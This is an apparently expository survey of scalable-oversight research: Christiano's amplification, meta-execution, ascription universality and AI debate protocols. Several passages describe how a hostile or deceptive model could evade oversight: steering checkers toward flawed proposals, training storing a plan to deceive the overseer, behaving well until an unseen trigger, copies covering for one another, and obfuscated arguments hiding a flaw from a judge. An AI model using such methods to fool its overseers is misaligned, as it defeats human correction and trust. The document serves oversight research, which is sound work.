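As an invented example, suppose a capability step adds 3 units of capability and multiplies errors by 10, and a reliability step removes 4 units and divides errors by 100. With base-10 logarithms, the left side is 3 and the right side is 2. Five capability steps and three reliability steps then gain 15 − 12 = 3 units, while errors fall tenfold. If a reliability step removed 7 units, the right side would be 3.5, and no mixture of steps could increase capability without also increasing errors.

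When the vote reduces ε to O(ε²), R grows as ε shrinks, so the condition holds for any sufficiently reliable starting model as long as Δ stays fixed. When the vote reduces errors only by a constant factor, the condition may not hold. Christiano thought it quite plausible, but far from certain, that it does. He wrote that if reliability amplification doesn't work well, cascading failures could be fatal to any attempt to build a powerful aligned agent out of weak ones.

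### A recurrence for the error rate

A simple recurrence, which is not from Christiano's proposal, illustrates how demanding this is. In each round, H asks b questions, three copies answer each one, and the majority answer counts. One wrong majority answer makes the result wrong. Engineers then distil the team into a new model, which adds an error of δ.

At least two of three copies fail with probability 3ε² − 2ε³, or about 3ε² when ε is small. Over b questions this becomes about 3bε², so the new model's error rate is

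ε′ ≈ 3bε² + δ.

With ten questions and perfect distillation, ε′ = 30ε², which is smaller than ε only if ε is below 1/30, or about 3.3%. An error rate above this threshold grows with every round, while one below it shrinks quickly. For example, an error rate of 0.1% becomes 0.003% after one round and about 3 in 100 million after two.

If distillation adds an error of 0.5%, the error rate stays constant from round to round when 30ε² − ε + 0.005 = 0, which has solutions near 0.6% and 2.7%. A model that starts at 2% improves to 1.7%, 1.4% and 1.1% over three rounds and settles near 0.6%. A model that starts at 3% deteriorates to 3.2%, 3.6% and 4.3%, and continues to get worse. These solutions exist only if δ, the error that distillation adds, is at most 1/(12b), or 0.83% for ten questions. Above that, no error rate stays constant, and even a perfect starting model degrades until the scheme fails.

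In this example, each round turns any model with an error rate below 2.7% into another such model, so the induction works with that property as S. But the error never falls below δ, because each round ends with distillation. Even a 0.6% failure rate would be disastrous if each failure were a deliberate attempt to harm the client.

John von Neumann studied a similar problem in 1952, when he asked how to compute reliably with unreliable components. His answer was to alternate stages of computation with stages of error correction, which *Reliable computation by large-alphabet formulas in the presence of noise* (2023) describes as the hallmark of his construction. Ordinary amplification corresponds to the computation and voting to the correction. Sun (2025), in *Noise Quantification and Control in Circuits via Strong Data-Processing Inequalities*, analyses the component von Neumann used, a gate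 that outputs the majority of three binary inputs. If each input is wrong with probability p and the gate itself errs with probability g, the output is wrong with probability

g + (1 − 2g)(3p² − 2p³).

When g is 1/6 or more, this is no lower than p for any p below one half. The gate's own error corresponds to δ because it occurs after the vote. A limit of 0.83% on δ is twenty times stricter than 1/6, mainly because each round of amplification also involves ten questions, any of which can go wrong.

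Sun also shows that, if p is below one half, a vote with enough inputs can bring the output's error arbitrarily close to the gate's own error. More voters would help in amplification too. With five copies, a majority fails with probability about 10ε³, so ten questions give ε′ ≈ 100ε³ + δ. If distillation is perfect, the starting error can then be as high as 10%.

This assumes that copies fail independently. Suppose a fraction c of each copy's failures happen to all copies at once. The vote removes none of these, so the recurrence gains a term bcε:

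ε′ ≈ bcε + 3b(1 − c)²ε² + δ.

When ε is small, ε² is much smaller, so the first term dominates. Errors can shrink only if bc is below 1, so c must be below 1/b, which is 10% for ten questions. The approximate limits for ten questions are as follows.

| Voters | Share of failures common to all copies (c) | Highest starting error, if δ = 0 | Highest tolerable δ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0 | 3.3% | 0.83% |
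| 3 | 5% | 1.8% | 0.23% |
| 5 | 0 | 10% | 3.8% |
| 5 | 5% | 7.6% | 1.5% |
| 3 or 5 | 10% or more | none | none |

Adding voters relaxes every limit except the one in the last row. The hostile proposals that win with probability q have a similar effect, since they add a term of about 3bqε. Even with fully independent copies, q would have to be below 1/(3b), or 3.3% for ten questions.

### When a vote works

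Copies of one model are unlikely to fail independently, because they all have the same weights, the numbers that training adjusts. If distillation introduces a mistake, every copy is likely to make it. In the extreme case, c is 1 and voting is useless, so the recurrence becomes ε′ ≈ bε + δ. With ten questions per round, an error rate of one in a million per distillation then grows to about 11% after six rounds. Engineers could train several models separately in each round and let them vote, at several times the cost. Even that may not be enough. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), different models that failed on a question chose the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average.

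Aksu makes the role of common causes more precise. Let s stand for everything the voters have in common in a given case, and p(s) for the probability that one voter is right in that case. As the number of voters increases, the probability that the majority is wrong approaches the probability that p(s) is below one half. So a large enough vote still finds the right answer if shared circumstances sometimes make each voter less accurate but still better than a coin toss. The vote may need to be very large, because with a correlation of 0.1 between voters, the vote shares of a thousand of them vary about as much as those of ten independent ones. Adding voters doesn't help in cases where shared circumstances make most of them wrong. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) applies a similar model to votes from 28 language models.

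Majority voting also works only if the copies that answer well tend to give the same answer. This is true of a calculation run three times, because there is only one right result. Christiano considers a case with 99 good answers and one bad one, where each copy picks among them at random. Three copies will almost always give three different answers. If the copies with good answers cannot agree on one of them, nothing distinguishes the bad answer from the rest, and the error rate can never fall below 1%.

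This is why Christiano has the copies discuss and approve proposals, so that they can support a good answer they did not think of themselves. Aksu calculates the effect of this checking. If a checker approves good answers with probability β and bad ones with probability α, its approval multiplies the odds that an answer is good by β/α. A checker that approves 80% of good answers and 20% of bad ones multiplies the odds by four. If an answer has a 55% chance of being good, five approvals in a row raise that chance to 99.92%. For a task with 121 parts, seven approvals for each part keep the risk of any error below 1%. Without checking, the same kind of delegation would almost certainly fail.

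The calculation assumes that the checkers' mistakes are independent, so five copies that read the same misleading evidence count as little more than one. It also assumes that α is fixed. A hostile copy would look for the bad proposals that checkers are most likely to approve, which raises α and can leave β/α close to 1.

How well a hostile copy can do this depends on its ability, and Christiano's scheme requires the copies to be roughly equal in ability. If one of the three is a malicious superintelligence and the other two are friendly humans, the humans will probably fare badly. Even if they never accept its proposal, it can steer them towards whichever of their own proposals has a flaw they cannot see. The probability that at least one of three copies is hostile is about 3ε, so if a hostile copy is much more capable than the others, voting could make failure up to three times as likely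 as using one copy.

Long tasks create a further difficulty. Suppose three copies plan a month of travel for the client, each with its own itinerary. The vote chooses one copy's first flight, after which the trip makes sense only as part of that copy's plan. If that copy later fails, the other two cannot continue because they don't have its plan. Christiano concluded that the copies must be able to write a common plan that serves as well as any private one. Alternatively, two of them could share a plan if the third could judge between them after a failure.

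### Inputs on which every copy fails

A reader of Christiano's proposal pointed out that voting makes failure more likely on questions that a copy usually gets wrong. If each copy fails on a question 80% of the time, a majority of three fails on it about 90% of the time. Christiano had excluded such questions from reliability amplification by requiring a benign policy to be benign on all inputs, and had proposed a separate method for them.

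He calls an input an attack if it makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively. For example, a clever argument might persuade a copy that it ought to sabotage the team's work, and showing the same argument to ten copies would persuade all ten. People have many such weaknesses, including susceptibility to threats and trickery, and a model that imitates a person well will have them too. Security amplification is the problem of combining agents into a system that is harder to attack than any one of them.

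Christiano measures security by how difficult it is to find an attack. The frequency of attacks among ordinary inputs matters less, since a fraudster does not choose emails at random. In an exchange with Dai, he said he wanted to preserve the property of being OK with high probability on any distribution of inputs that is easy enough to sample from. This is weaker than a worst-case guarantee because it allows attacks to exist as long as nobody with realistic resources can find one.

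Christiano and Dai disagreed about how much this concession helps. Christiano would have accepted a system that withstands attackers no smarter than the best AI that anyone could build with the available computing power. Dai knew of only two ways to secure a computer system, which were to prove it secure or to find its weaknesses before an attacker does. He did not see how to state Christiano's limit on attackers precisely enough to use it in a proof, and finding the weaknesses first fails against any attacker even slightly smarter than the testers. Christiano therefore needed a method that removes weaknesses without anyone having to find them first.

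### Meta-execution

He proposed breaking inputs into pieces too small to contain an attack. In meta-execution, an agent sees a short message containing pointers to other messages, never a whole input. It can follow a pointer, create another agent, send an agent a question, or reply to whoever asked.

Suppose an email asks the client's assistant for the client's bank password. The first copy of the assistant sees only that an email has arrived with sender [1] and text [2], and must decide what to do. It asks one copy whether the client knows [1] and another what [2] asks for. The copy given [2] divides the text into sentences and passes each to a further copy, which may divide it into words. The first copy learns that the email requests [3] and that the client keeps [3] secret. It can then refuse without reading the email's persuasive story about a frozen account.

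Each agent has a budget of operations and must give part of it to any agent it questions, so the process has to end. Messages and agents never change once they are created. When an agent answers a question, this creates a new version of it that remembers the exchange, and the earlier version stays available. Christiano preferred this arrangement because an agent needs to know only how to answer helpfully. If agents could alter a shared memory, each would also need to know which changes the others relied on it not to make.

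Although an attacker chooses the email, the copies can be cautious in how they describe its contents to one another. Christiano considered an agent that fails whenever it sees a certain phrase, which nobody knows. Copies that handle one word at a time could work out what a sentence means without any of them seeing the phrase. They would still have to write many phrases of their own, but they could vary their wording at random. The attacker would then have to construct a situation in which the copies were likely to produce the phrase themselves. The phrase might also appear by accident in a long computation, but voting can reduce chance failures of this kind.

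### Measuring the difficulty of an attack

The argument that this improves security resembles an induction. Suppose queries have some measure of complexity, and copies can split any query into simpler ones until they reach foundational queries, which they answer directly. Let k₀ be the greatest complexity of a foundational query and k_A the complexity of the simplest attack on an individual. If k_A is greater than k₀, copies can split any query as complex as an attack until every piece has complexity below k_A and is therefore safe. The simplest attack on the group must then be more complex than k_A. Repeating this with groups made of groups should raise the complexity of the simplest attack further, until no attacker can find one.

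To define complexity, Christiano imagined choosing queries at random by a variety of methods that are not deliberately harmful. If µ(Q) is the probability of ending up with query Q, then its complexity is

k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With base-2 logarithms, a query that comes up once in about a million draws has a complexity of 20 bits. An attacker who could only draw from µ would need about 2ᵏ draws to find a query of complexity k, so k measures the search effort.

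One of the methods of choosing, which Christiano used half of the time, is to draw a query at random and then take one of the subqueries that arise in answering it. Suppose that Q′ is a subquery of several queries Q₁, Q₂ and so on, each of which has N subqueries. This method alone makes µ(Q′) at least

(µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …)/(2N).

The subquery Q′ is simpler than Q₁ if it is more probable, which is guaranteed if Q₁ accounts for less than 1/(2N) of the sum in brackets. With N = 16 subqueries, 1/(2N) is 1/32, or 2⁻⁵, so a person who saw only the subquery should have less than a 1 in 32 chance of guessing which query it came from. This means each subquery must discard about five bits of information about the original query.

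In the password example, asking whether a sender is among the client's contacts easily meets this standard because the same question comes up for almost any email, but asking whether the email is genuine while quoting everything except the greeting does not. The requirement becomes stricter as H divides the work into more subqueries. With 1,000 subqueries, each has to discard about 11 bits.

Christiano was sure this was not the right definition. The measure makes subqueries probable partly because he built them into the sampling method. He thought a better definition would need a structure in which any small set of subquestions could have come from a much larger set of questions. Until someone finds such a structure for real tasks, the argument shows what H's way of dividing questions must achieve, but not that any actual way does so.

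### Testing the base case

Developers could directly test the base case, that foundational queries contain no attack on a careful person. Christiano estimated that one person inventing a query every 30 seconds during working hours would produce about 200,000 a year, so ten people would produce two million. If they tried to make the queries harmful, he expected them to find attacks 10 to 1,000 times as often as random sampling would. He concluded that it would be easy to test whether 100 million random queries contain an attack.

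He would have been surprised if such a search found an attack on a careful overseer, and thought developers could probably strengthen the overseer if it did. He felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ queries would contain no attacks and fairly unsafe assuming the same of a number like 10³⁰, and was unsure where between them attacks would appear. That range corresponds to about 27 to 100 bits of complexity.

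The estimate depends heavily on the testers' skill. If two million random queries contain no attack, one can be 95% confident only that fewer than about 1.5 in a million are attacks. Getting from two million to 100 million requires assuming that people who look for attacks find them 50 times as often as random queries would. That is plausible for attacks people can imagine, but less so for a string of words that nobody would think of as dangerous.

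The tested set may also be too small to work with. Christiano described the overseer that remains after enough splitting as one who can respond only to the billion most common queries. The billionth most common query has a probability of at most one in a billion, so a test of 100 million draws would probably miss it. There must either be fewer than a billion foundational queries or a larger test.

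### Skills that do not come apart

A small set of safe queries is useful only if copies can do difficult work by combining them. Some human abilities seem hard to break down this way, and Dai gives the example of translation. A person who has learned French from many examples can translate a sentence but cannot explain most of what goes into the translation, so they cannot divide the task into parts that others could do without seeing the sentence. Christiano accepted this and proposed dividing the task anyway. The translations would get worse, and after enough splitting the overseer might know no French and just recommend a dictionary.

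Christiano hoped that many copies of this limited overseer could still learn what they needed from outside, for example by consulting people who know French, but he did not know whether the overseer would retain enough ability for groups of copies to become arbitrarily capable. Dai argued that to match a modern translation program, the copies would have to act as "human transistors", each doing one tiny step of the program's arithmetic without using any knowledge of language. He asked why developers should not just run the program instead. Christiano's main answer was that amplification and distillation could turn a correct but impractically slow method into a fast model.

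That answer works only if people can first describe a correct method. They could not do this for translation, so engineers train translation programs on examples. Dai's argument about corrigibility suggests that they could not do it for judging what a user wants either. Christiano thought that if amplification worked well, there was about an even chance that it would use a small core of reasoning that people understood explicitly. Otherwise, he expected it to use a messier core learned from humans.

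### Arguments that stay convincing

Some attacks might survive any amount of splitting. Christiano considered arguments that would persuade a person without giving any real reason to believe their conclusions. In meta-execution, copies would handle such an argument abstractly rather than read it and react. They would ask whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b], then examine whether the resulting chain of steps justified being convinced. If a step was itself deceptive, they could divide it further.

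But an argument could be convincing when a person reads it, when they examine how they judged it, and at every further level of examination. Security amplification would not make such an argument harder to use, so the difficulty of finding one would limit the system's security no matter how many rounds developers ran.

Christiano found it hard to construct a plausible example of an unreasonable argument that passes every test. He was not sure that such an argument should count as unreasonable, since people would be accepting it for reasons they endorse. Dai's case of an honest system with a biased moral philosophy suggests how one might arise. If the same bias affects how people judge an argument and how they judge their own judgement, another level of examination will not reveal it, and the copies would all agree because they share the bias.

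Intuitions that people cannot explain are a related weakness. An attacker might build a case that depends on a person's immediate reaction to a disturbing thought experiment. Christiano suggested presenting the thought experiment in many versions, with the details changed at random, and treating the reaction as one piece of evidence among others. This protects against reactions to particular wording, but it doesn't help if the intuition itself is wrong.

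After a summer of experimenting with meta-execution as a way to automate programming, Christiano was more optimistic about such claims, though he expected it to be hard to tell whether the method made a system more secure. In a note he later added to his proposal, he wrote that he still found the basic approach plausible, but that it had become clear to him that meta-execution could not work on its own. The measure of complexity protects only the individual copies, so it does not answer Langlois's objection about the group as a whole.

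Even a method that worked would remove only the weaknesses that came from H, and each distillation can introduce new ones. Suppose that a round of security amplification adds 5 bits to the complexity of the simplest attack, but that training always leaves some attack of 40 bits. Starting from 27 bits, the complexity of the simplest attack rises to 32, 37 and then 40, where it stays. An attacker who can search through more than 2⁴⁰ messages, about a trillion, will probably succeed against the fiftieth model as well as the third. Christiano also warned that security amplification could not protect an overseer from the model it is training, because the distillation in each round depends on an overseer that understands the model.

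## Proofs about the overseer: whether it can know what the trained model knows

An overseer can be benign, reliable and hard to attack and still reward harmful behaviour, because it can penalise only what it notices. Christiano's example is a model being trained to write original fiction. If the model copies a passage from an obscure book, it needs to remember only that book, but the overseer would have to search every book to find the source. If the overseer misses the copying, the story earns a high score and training reinforces the behaviour. Greater intelligence doesn't help the overseer here, because it lacks a particular fact. Christiano calls the problem of giving an overseer such facts informed oversight.

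The problem is most obvious when the team scores the new model's attempts. It also arises with imitation, because the copy is never exact and someone has to judge whether the differences matter.

If the overseer knew everything the model knows, the problem would disappear. Let U(a) be how good action a is for the user, and suppose the overseer rewards each action with its own estimate of U(a). If training works, the model picks a₁ over a₂ only if a₁ earns more reward, which means the overseer expects a₁ to be better. If we would trust the overseer's estimate even after learning what the model believes, we should expect a₁ to be better too. It is difficult to say exactly what that trust requires, and then to build an overseer that meets those requirements.

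### Ascription universality

Christiano's *Towards formalizing universality* (2019) proposes a definition in four steps. The first is to decide what the overseer, A, believes. This is simple because A answers questions in English.

The second step does the same for an arbitrary computation C, such as a neural network and the process that trained it. C may not use language, or may not answer honestly, so Christiano considers every reasonable way of ascribing beliefs to it. If C plays chess, we can assume it is trying to win and infer from its moves that it expects a certain line to favour Black. If C outputs 1 for some number and would have output 0 had the number been composite, we can say C knows the number is prime. Different methods may ascribe different beliefs to the same computation, and A has to compete with all of them. A method is unreasonable if it does the hard work instead of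 C. For example, a program that answers yes to everything does not know Fermat's last theorem, even though it answers yes when asked if the theorem is true.

The third step compares the two sets of beliefs. It would be too much to ask that A be more accurate than C on every question, because C will sometimes be right by luck. Christiano instead judges both from the viewpoint of a third party. Write 𝔼 for the third party's expectations, 𝔼¹ for A's and 𝔼² for those ascribed to C. Then 𝔼¹ dominates 𝔼² if, for every bounded quantity X and every suitable statement Φ about the two sets of beliefs,

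𝔼[X | Φ] = 𝔼[𝔼¹[X] | Φ].

The left side is the third party's estimate of X after learning Φ, and the right side is its estimate of what A would say. Suppose X is the cost of cancelling the client's hotel booking, which A puts at 50 dollars and C at 400. After learning both numbers, the third party must expect 50 dollars. C's estimate adds nothing, because A has already taken into account whatever C based it on. Suitable statements are simple ones that depend, roughly, on finitely many estimates known to limited precision. Christiano adds this restriction to avoid paradoxes when X is about what A or C believes.

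In the fourth step, Christiano defines a family of overseers, A[C], one for each computation C, because no fixed overseer can dominate every computation; there is always a larger one. In the idealised version, A[C] depends only on how complex C is. In the practical version, it can also use C as a hint, for instance by inspecting a network's weights throughout training. The family is ascription universal if A[C] dominates C for every C, under any reasonable method of ascribing beliefs to C. Christiano wanted A[C] to be only slightly more powerful than C. One of his targets was a version of HCH that, with a budget of kn, dominates itself with a budget of n, for some constant k above 1.

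### A search that finds a deductive program

Christiano tests the definition on computations that resemble machine learning. C searches through programs until it finds one, f, that correctly answers a set of historical questions, then uses f to answer new ones. In the easiest case, f makes short deductions from a few axioms, such as the rules of poker and the claim that a certain player's eyes tend to twitch when he is lying.

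An overseer that can see the historical data may be able to reach the same conclusions as C. It follows f's deductions, finds that the axioms make the data probable, and concludes by Bayes' rule that the axioms are probably true. It can then make the same deductions about new questions. Suppose, with invented numbers, that predictions based on the claim about twitching were correct in 48 of 60 past hands, and that such predictions should be correct 80% of the time if the claim is true and 50% if it is false. This record is then about 105,000 times as probable if the claim is true as if it is false, which raises a prior probability of one in 1,000 to 99%.

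But the record fits equally well with the hypothesis that f is right only in cases people can check. Past success doesn't change the ratio between the two hypotheses' probabilities, so the overseer's confidence depends on how plausible each was beforehand. This matters most if f makes good predictions in order to earn trust that it will later exploit. To dominate such a program, the overseer has to know what is happening inside it.

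The overseer could also know less than the trained model because it cannot interpret f. Suppose f predicts events by simulating, atom by atom, a room with Alice in it. The simulation may determine whether Alice is angry, but it represents this only as a fact about atoms. The overseer has to find a "bridging" hypothesis that connects the atoms to Alice's mood. Christiano hoped that finding this hypothesis would not be much harder than finding f.

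Christiano's hardest example is a program that forecasts the stock market by filling in a large table of numbers according to a mathematical rule. One entry is the forecast, and the others encode beliefs about related events. Good forecasts are evidence that the forecast entry can be trusted, but the overseer also has to work out what the other entries mean and whether to trust them. An argument for why the rule works might be much longer than the program and harder to find, and some successful programs may have no such argument. Christiano thought a sufficiently careful Bayesian could still learn to trust the right interpretation, but called this "pretty speculative". He was more worried about opaque programs that work than about programs that design other programs, because an overseer that understands the designer also understands the designer's reasons for trusting the design.

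### Informality and viewpoint

The definition is informal. Christiano gives examples of reasonable ways to ascribe beliefs but no rule for recognising them, which he considers the largest gap. One of his examples depends on what a program would have done if a mathematical fact had been false, and he was unsure whether anyone could make that precise.

Universality also depends on the viewpoint 𝔼. A universal overseer must know everything that the third party with that viewpoint knows. A debate judged by Alice therefore cannot be universal from Christiano's viewpoint unless he believes that Alice knows everything he knows. Developers might conclude that their system serves its users well while the users, who have different beliefs, disagree. This is a particular problem for meta-execution, because a person who sees only small pieces of the input loses some knowledge and so cannot be universal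 from a fully informed viewpoint. One would have to judge the scheme from a less informed viewpoint, then explain why that viewpoint is good enough.

Even a universal overseer can be wrong, because dominance means only that we do not expect C to trick A[C]. If someone selects among many computations, one of them may trick the overseer by luck. Christiano therefore requires the overseer to dominate the whole process, including the selection. Training is one such process. Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that training could compute a plan for deceiving the overseer and store only the resulting behaviour in the network. No reasonable method would then ascribe the plan to the finished network, so an overseer that dominated only the network could miss it.

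### Universality in the induction

Universality gives a more exact form to the condition that the team be capable enough to supervise its successor. The distillation step becomes:

If Amplify(H, A[n]) has S and dominates the process that trains A[n+1], then A[n+1] has S.

The team has to dominate the training in every round, and the training also has to work on unfamiliar inputs. For example, a model could behave well until it sees the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has factored. Those factors would never appear in training, so the overseer would have no bad behaviour to penalise.

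The size of k also matters. Suppose k is 3 and the team does the work of 3,000 copies of A[n]. The team could then oversee a model that knows as much as 1,000 copies. But perfect distillation would produce a model that knows as much as the whole team, three times as much as the team could oversee. The team would need about three times as many resources for judging the new model as for producing the answers it learns to give.

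The base case also becomes harder, because H alone has to dominate the training of A[0]. This is plausible if A[0] is something like a straight line fitted to data, but a large network trained on years of H's emails may learn patterns that H never noticed.

Christiano did not prove that any amplified team is universal. He thought none of his practical proposals was plausibly universal without some additional mechanism.

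### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

An amplified team gains knowledge by splitting questions, so it can be universal only if splitting brings out what the model knows. The relevant theorems mostly concern debate, in which two AI models argue about an answer and a person judges. One debater supports its answer with several claims, the other picks one to dispute, and they repeat this until they reach a claim simple enough for the judge to check. Amplification trains a model to imitate a whole tree of questions and subquestions, while debate follows one path through a similar tree, as Beth Barnes, who studied debate at OpenAI, explained in a 2021 interview on the AI safety research podcast AXRP.

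The first theorem came in 2018, when Geoffrey Irving, Christiano and Dario Amodei proved that a judge with limited time can settle any problem in PSPACE by judging a debate. PSPACE includes problems thought to require exponentially long computations. But the proof assumes that the debaters have unlimited computing power, so the honest debater can always find the other's false claim.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) describes debates about physics problems between people who knew physics, before judges who knew little physics. A dishonest debater could often build an argument with a fatal error that was very hard to locate. Both debaters knew the conclusion was false, but neither knew which step was wrong. Barnes and Christiano call this an obfuscated argument.

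They give a recipe in formal logic. Suppose a debater wants to defend a false statement F. It picks an unrelated statement P that has a 50% chance of being true, and makes two claims:

1. P is true.
2. If P is true, then F is true.

Exactly one of these claims is false, the first if P is false and the second if P is true. An opponent who doesn't know whether P is true cannot tell which claim to attack. The dishonest debater then splits each claim in two by the same method, using new statements. After ten rounds there are 1,024 claims, exactly one of which is false, and each is equally likely to be the false one. A judge who checks ten of them at random has about a 1% chance of finding it.

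The honest debater can say only that each claim has a small chance of being wrong, but a dishonest debater can say the same about a correct argument with 1,024 steps. In both cases the judge sees a long argument that one debater asks them to trust and the other says has a flaw somewhere. Every step the judge checks in the honest argument is correct, but so are almost all the steps in the dishonest one.

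It would help if the honest debater could explain why an argument looks suspicious. In the physics debates, though, the suspicion often came from a feeling, built up over many problems, that a certain approach would get messy. Experts can be justifiably 90% confident in many claims they could not prove to a layperson in a reasonable time.

This breaks decomposition as a way to supervise a model. In amplification, an obfuscated argument corresponds to a decomposition that includes questions the model cannot answer. A commenter on the 2020 post noted that one cannot always tell such a tree of questions from a good one without expanding all of it. Suppose A[n+1] recommends an investment that it knows, from patterns in its training data, will lose money. The team asks 1,024 subquestions, gets reassuring answers to all of them, and approves. The model knows something the team does not, so the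 team does not dominate it.

Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computing power, an argument can be trusted only if it is small enough for them to check, or robust enough to stay correct unless it contains many flaws. In complexity terms, the class of problems that debate can solve shrinks from PSPACE to MA, the problems whose answers have a proof short enough to write out and check in full. The later theorems develop these two kinds of trustworthy argument.

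### Writing the whole argument out

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) takes the first route. It represents human judgement as an oracle, a black box that answers questions without showing how. This rules out the classical methods for a weak checker to verify a single powerful program's claims, because those methods need the exact rules of the computation, but a debate between two competing programs can work without those rules.

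The protocol must meet two conditions:

- Completeness: if the claim is true, a debater who honestly defends it wins with probability at least c, where c is above one half, against any opponent.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, a debater who honestly attacks it holds the other side's chance of winning to at most s, where s is below one half.

The opponent may have unlimited computing power, but the honest debater must be efficient. The basic theorem covers any problem that a computation with access to human judgement can solve in T steps using S units of memory. It gives a protocol in which the honest debater needs on the order of T log T steps, the judge needs on the order of S log T, and the number of human judgements stays constant however long the computation is. For a computation of a million steps, log T is about 20, so the honest debater does roughly 20 times the original work,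 up to a constant factor. Brown-Cohen and colleagues extended the result to human judgements that vary at random, and checked that proof with Lean, a program for verifying mathematics.

Obfuscation fails because the debaters commit to every step, so an honest opponent can follow the same steps and point to a wrong one. This requires a complete line of reasoning that a person could in principle have checked. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* explains that this may be impractical because an argument that is short in terms an AI system can judge may be too long to write out in terms a person can judge.

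The theorem also doesn't show that training will find honest strategies, only that those strategies win. During training, the models predict what a person would say, and actual people make only the final judgements. When the system is in use, no person takes part, and users trust the first model's answer unless the second model objects. Safety then depends on the second model still being able and inclined to object.

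### Estimating where the flaw might be

*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) takes the second route, relying on robust arguments. The first debater, Alice, splits a claim into subclaims. The second, Bob, estimates how likely the various combinations of true and false subclaims are, but doesn't have to find the false one. Alice then picks a subclaim and says whether Bob's probability for it is too high or too low. She earns a reward if the next round, or a human judgement in the last round, shows she is right.

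In the earlier example of the false statement F, Bob says that exactly one of the two claims is false, with a 50% chance for each. This is consistent with his view that F is false. Alice doesn't know which claim is false either, so she can't tell whether his probability for either claim is too high or too low, and she gains nothing on average. Splitting the claims further doesn't help her, because Bob can spread his uncertainty across the new claims.

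The drawback is that Bob can also spread small doubts over a correct argument. If 100 claims must all be true, a 1% doubt about each may be enough to reject the conclusion. Correct arguments therefore need to be stable. Suppose each subclaim's answer changes with probability at most ε. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion then changes with probability at most ρε, for every ε and however the changes are correlated. An argument that needs all of its q subclaims has ρ = q. The paper's example of a more stable argument is a majority vote among medical studies, two thirds of which find that a drug works. The majority changes only if at least a quarter of the favourable studies are wrong, so ρ is 4.

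The main theorem concerns debates with d levels of splitting. If Alice can answer every subquestion and her argument is ρ-stable on nearly all questions, then by being honest she earns an expected payoff of at least 1/ρ^(d+1) on nearly all of them, against any Bob. Conversely, for every strategy of Alice's there is a Bob, whose computing needs are limited relative to hers, who holds her average payoff to at most

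P(Alice is right)/ρ^(d+1) + η,

where η is a small number that more computation by Bob can reduce. Alice can therefore reach the honest payoff only by answering nearly all questions correctly. The second half doesn't require stability, so an unstable argument may cause the protocol to reject a correct answer but does not help Alice defend a false one.

A second theorem shows how demanding the conditions are. If each of the two conditions on Alice's arguments fails on at most a fraction ε/ρ^(d+1) of questions, then she answers more than a fraction 1 − 5ε of questions correctly once training has settled into the right kind of equilibrium. With ρ = 4, five levels (d = 5) and ε = 1%, the theorem guarantees over 95% accuracy only if each condition fails on no more than about one question in 410,000.

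Another difficulty is the amount of computation Bob needs. The bound on it contains the factor 2^(3q), where q is the number of subclaims, and this factor is about a billion for ten subclaims. But arguments are often stable because they combine many pieces of evidence, and for a vote among 99 studies, the bound is too large to be useful.

The theorem also doesn't show that training would find a good Bob. To prove that one exists, Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe a procedure that improves his estimates step by step, but nobody could run it because each step needs the true answers. Bob's winning strategy also depends on Alice's, so training has to let Bob adapt to each Alice before she changes. And the guarantee holds only on average over a distribution of questions, which is too weak for an induction that needs worst-case safety.

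An early version of the proof defined stability in terms of conditional probabilities, which made the main theorem wrong. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and corrected the error, and the revised version appeared in July 2026.

### How much checking is unavoidable

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026), a later paper by the same three researchers and Jonah Brown-Cohen, gives a simpler protocol. Alice splits her claim into subclaims and states which are true. Bob first checks how sensitive her conclusion is to mistakes, and she loses if the sensitivity is above a limit ρ. Otherwise, Bob picks a subclaim at random, with probabilities that depend on the structure of the argument, and the debate continues from there.

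If Alice's conclusion is false, then with probability at least 1/ρ Bob picks a subclaim that she answered wrongly. For example, suppose she claims that two thirds of the papers in a field support some assumption, when most do not. At least a quarter of the papers she counts as supporting it do not, so Bob exposes her at least a quarter of the time if he picks at random from the papers she counted. Over d levels, he catches her with probability at least 1/ρ^d, and repeating the debate raises that probability.

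The measure of sensitivity is fractional block sensitivity, which is equivalent to ρ-stability. For a majority vote, it equals the number of subclaims Alice calls true divided by the number that would have to be false to change the result. The table applies this measure to five levels of arguments of the same form, each splitting a claim into 99 subclaims. A full check would cover about 9.5 billion final claims.

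| Form of the argument | Sensitivity ρ | Debates per catch, at most (ρ⁵) |
|---|---|---|
| Majority, all 99 called true | 2.0 | 30 |
| Majority, 66 called true | 3.9 | 880 |
| Majority, 50 called true | 50 | 310 million |
| All 99 must be true | 99 | 9.5 billion |

This protocol improves on the 2025 one in two ways. Its guarantee holds for each question separately, and honesty is the best strategy for each debater whatever the other does. Bob does not need to know which subclaims are false or to adapt to Alice, which should make training easier. But the guarantee still applies only if Bob follows the rules exactly, so a trained network that usually follows them could fail on some inputs.

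Li and colleagues also prove that no protocol of this general kind can do much better. Suppose every split in a correct argument has sensitivity at least ρ, and the final claims are all different. Then reaching the right verdict with probability 1 − ε takes at least (1 − 2ε)ρ^d human judgements, even if Bob is honest and the whole tree is visible. For example, an argument that splits in two at each of 20 levels, and in which every part must be true, has sensitivity 2. Judging it with 95% reliability requires about 944,000 judgements, nearly as many as there are final claims. No change to the rules of debate can avoid this while human judgement remains a black box. Progress would require another assumption, perhaps one that uses Bob's ability to solve the same problems as Alice.

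### Doing without a second debater

All of these protocols need two models, at least one of which is honest. Chen, Kalai and Xi (2026), in *How to Avoid Debate*, object that the models may differ in ability and may both lack a reason to tell the truth. This lack of incentive is a known problem when a single model is trained in both roles, because copies that cover for one another can all earn high rewards.

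Chen and colleagues' alternative uses one untrusted model and a checker. It works if the result of a computation stays the same when up to a fraction ε of the human judgements in it are wrong. In their most efficient protocol, the checker needs on the order of 1/ε human judgements. If the computation tolerates 1% errors, the checker needs hundreds of judgements, however many the computation itself uses. This protocol is secure only against models with limited computing power. They also cover oracles that follow a simple algebraic formula, which could describe a database but probably not a person.

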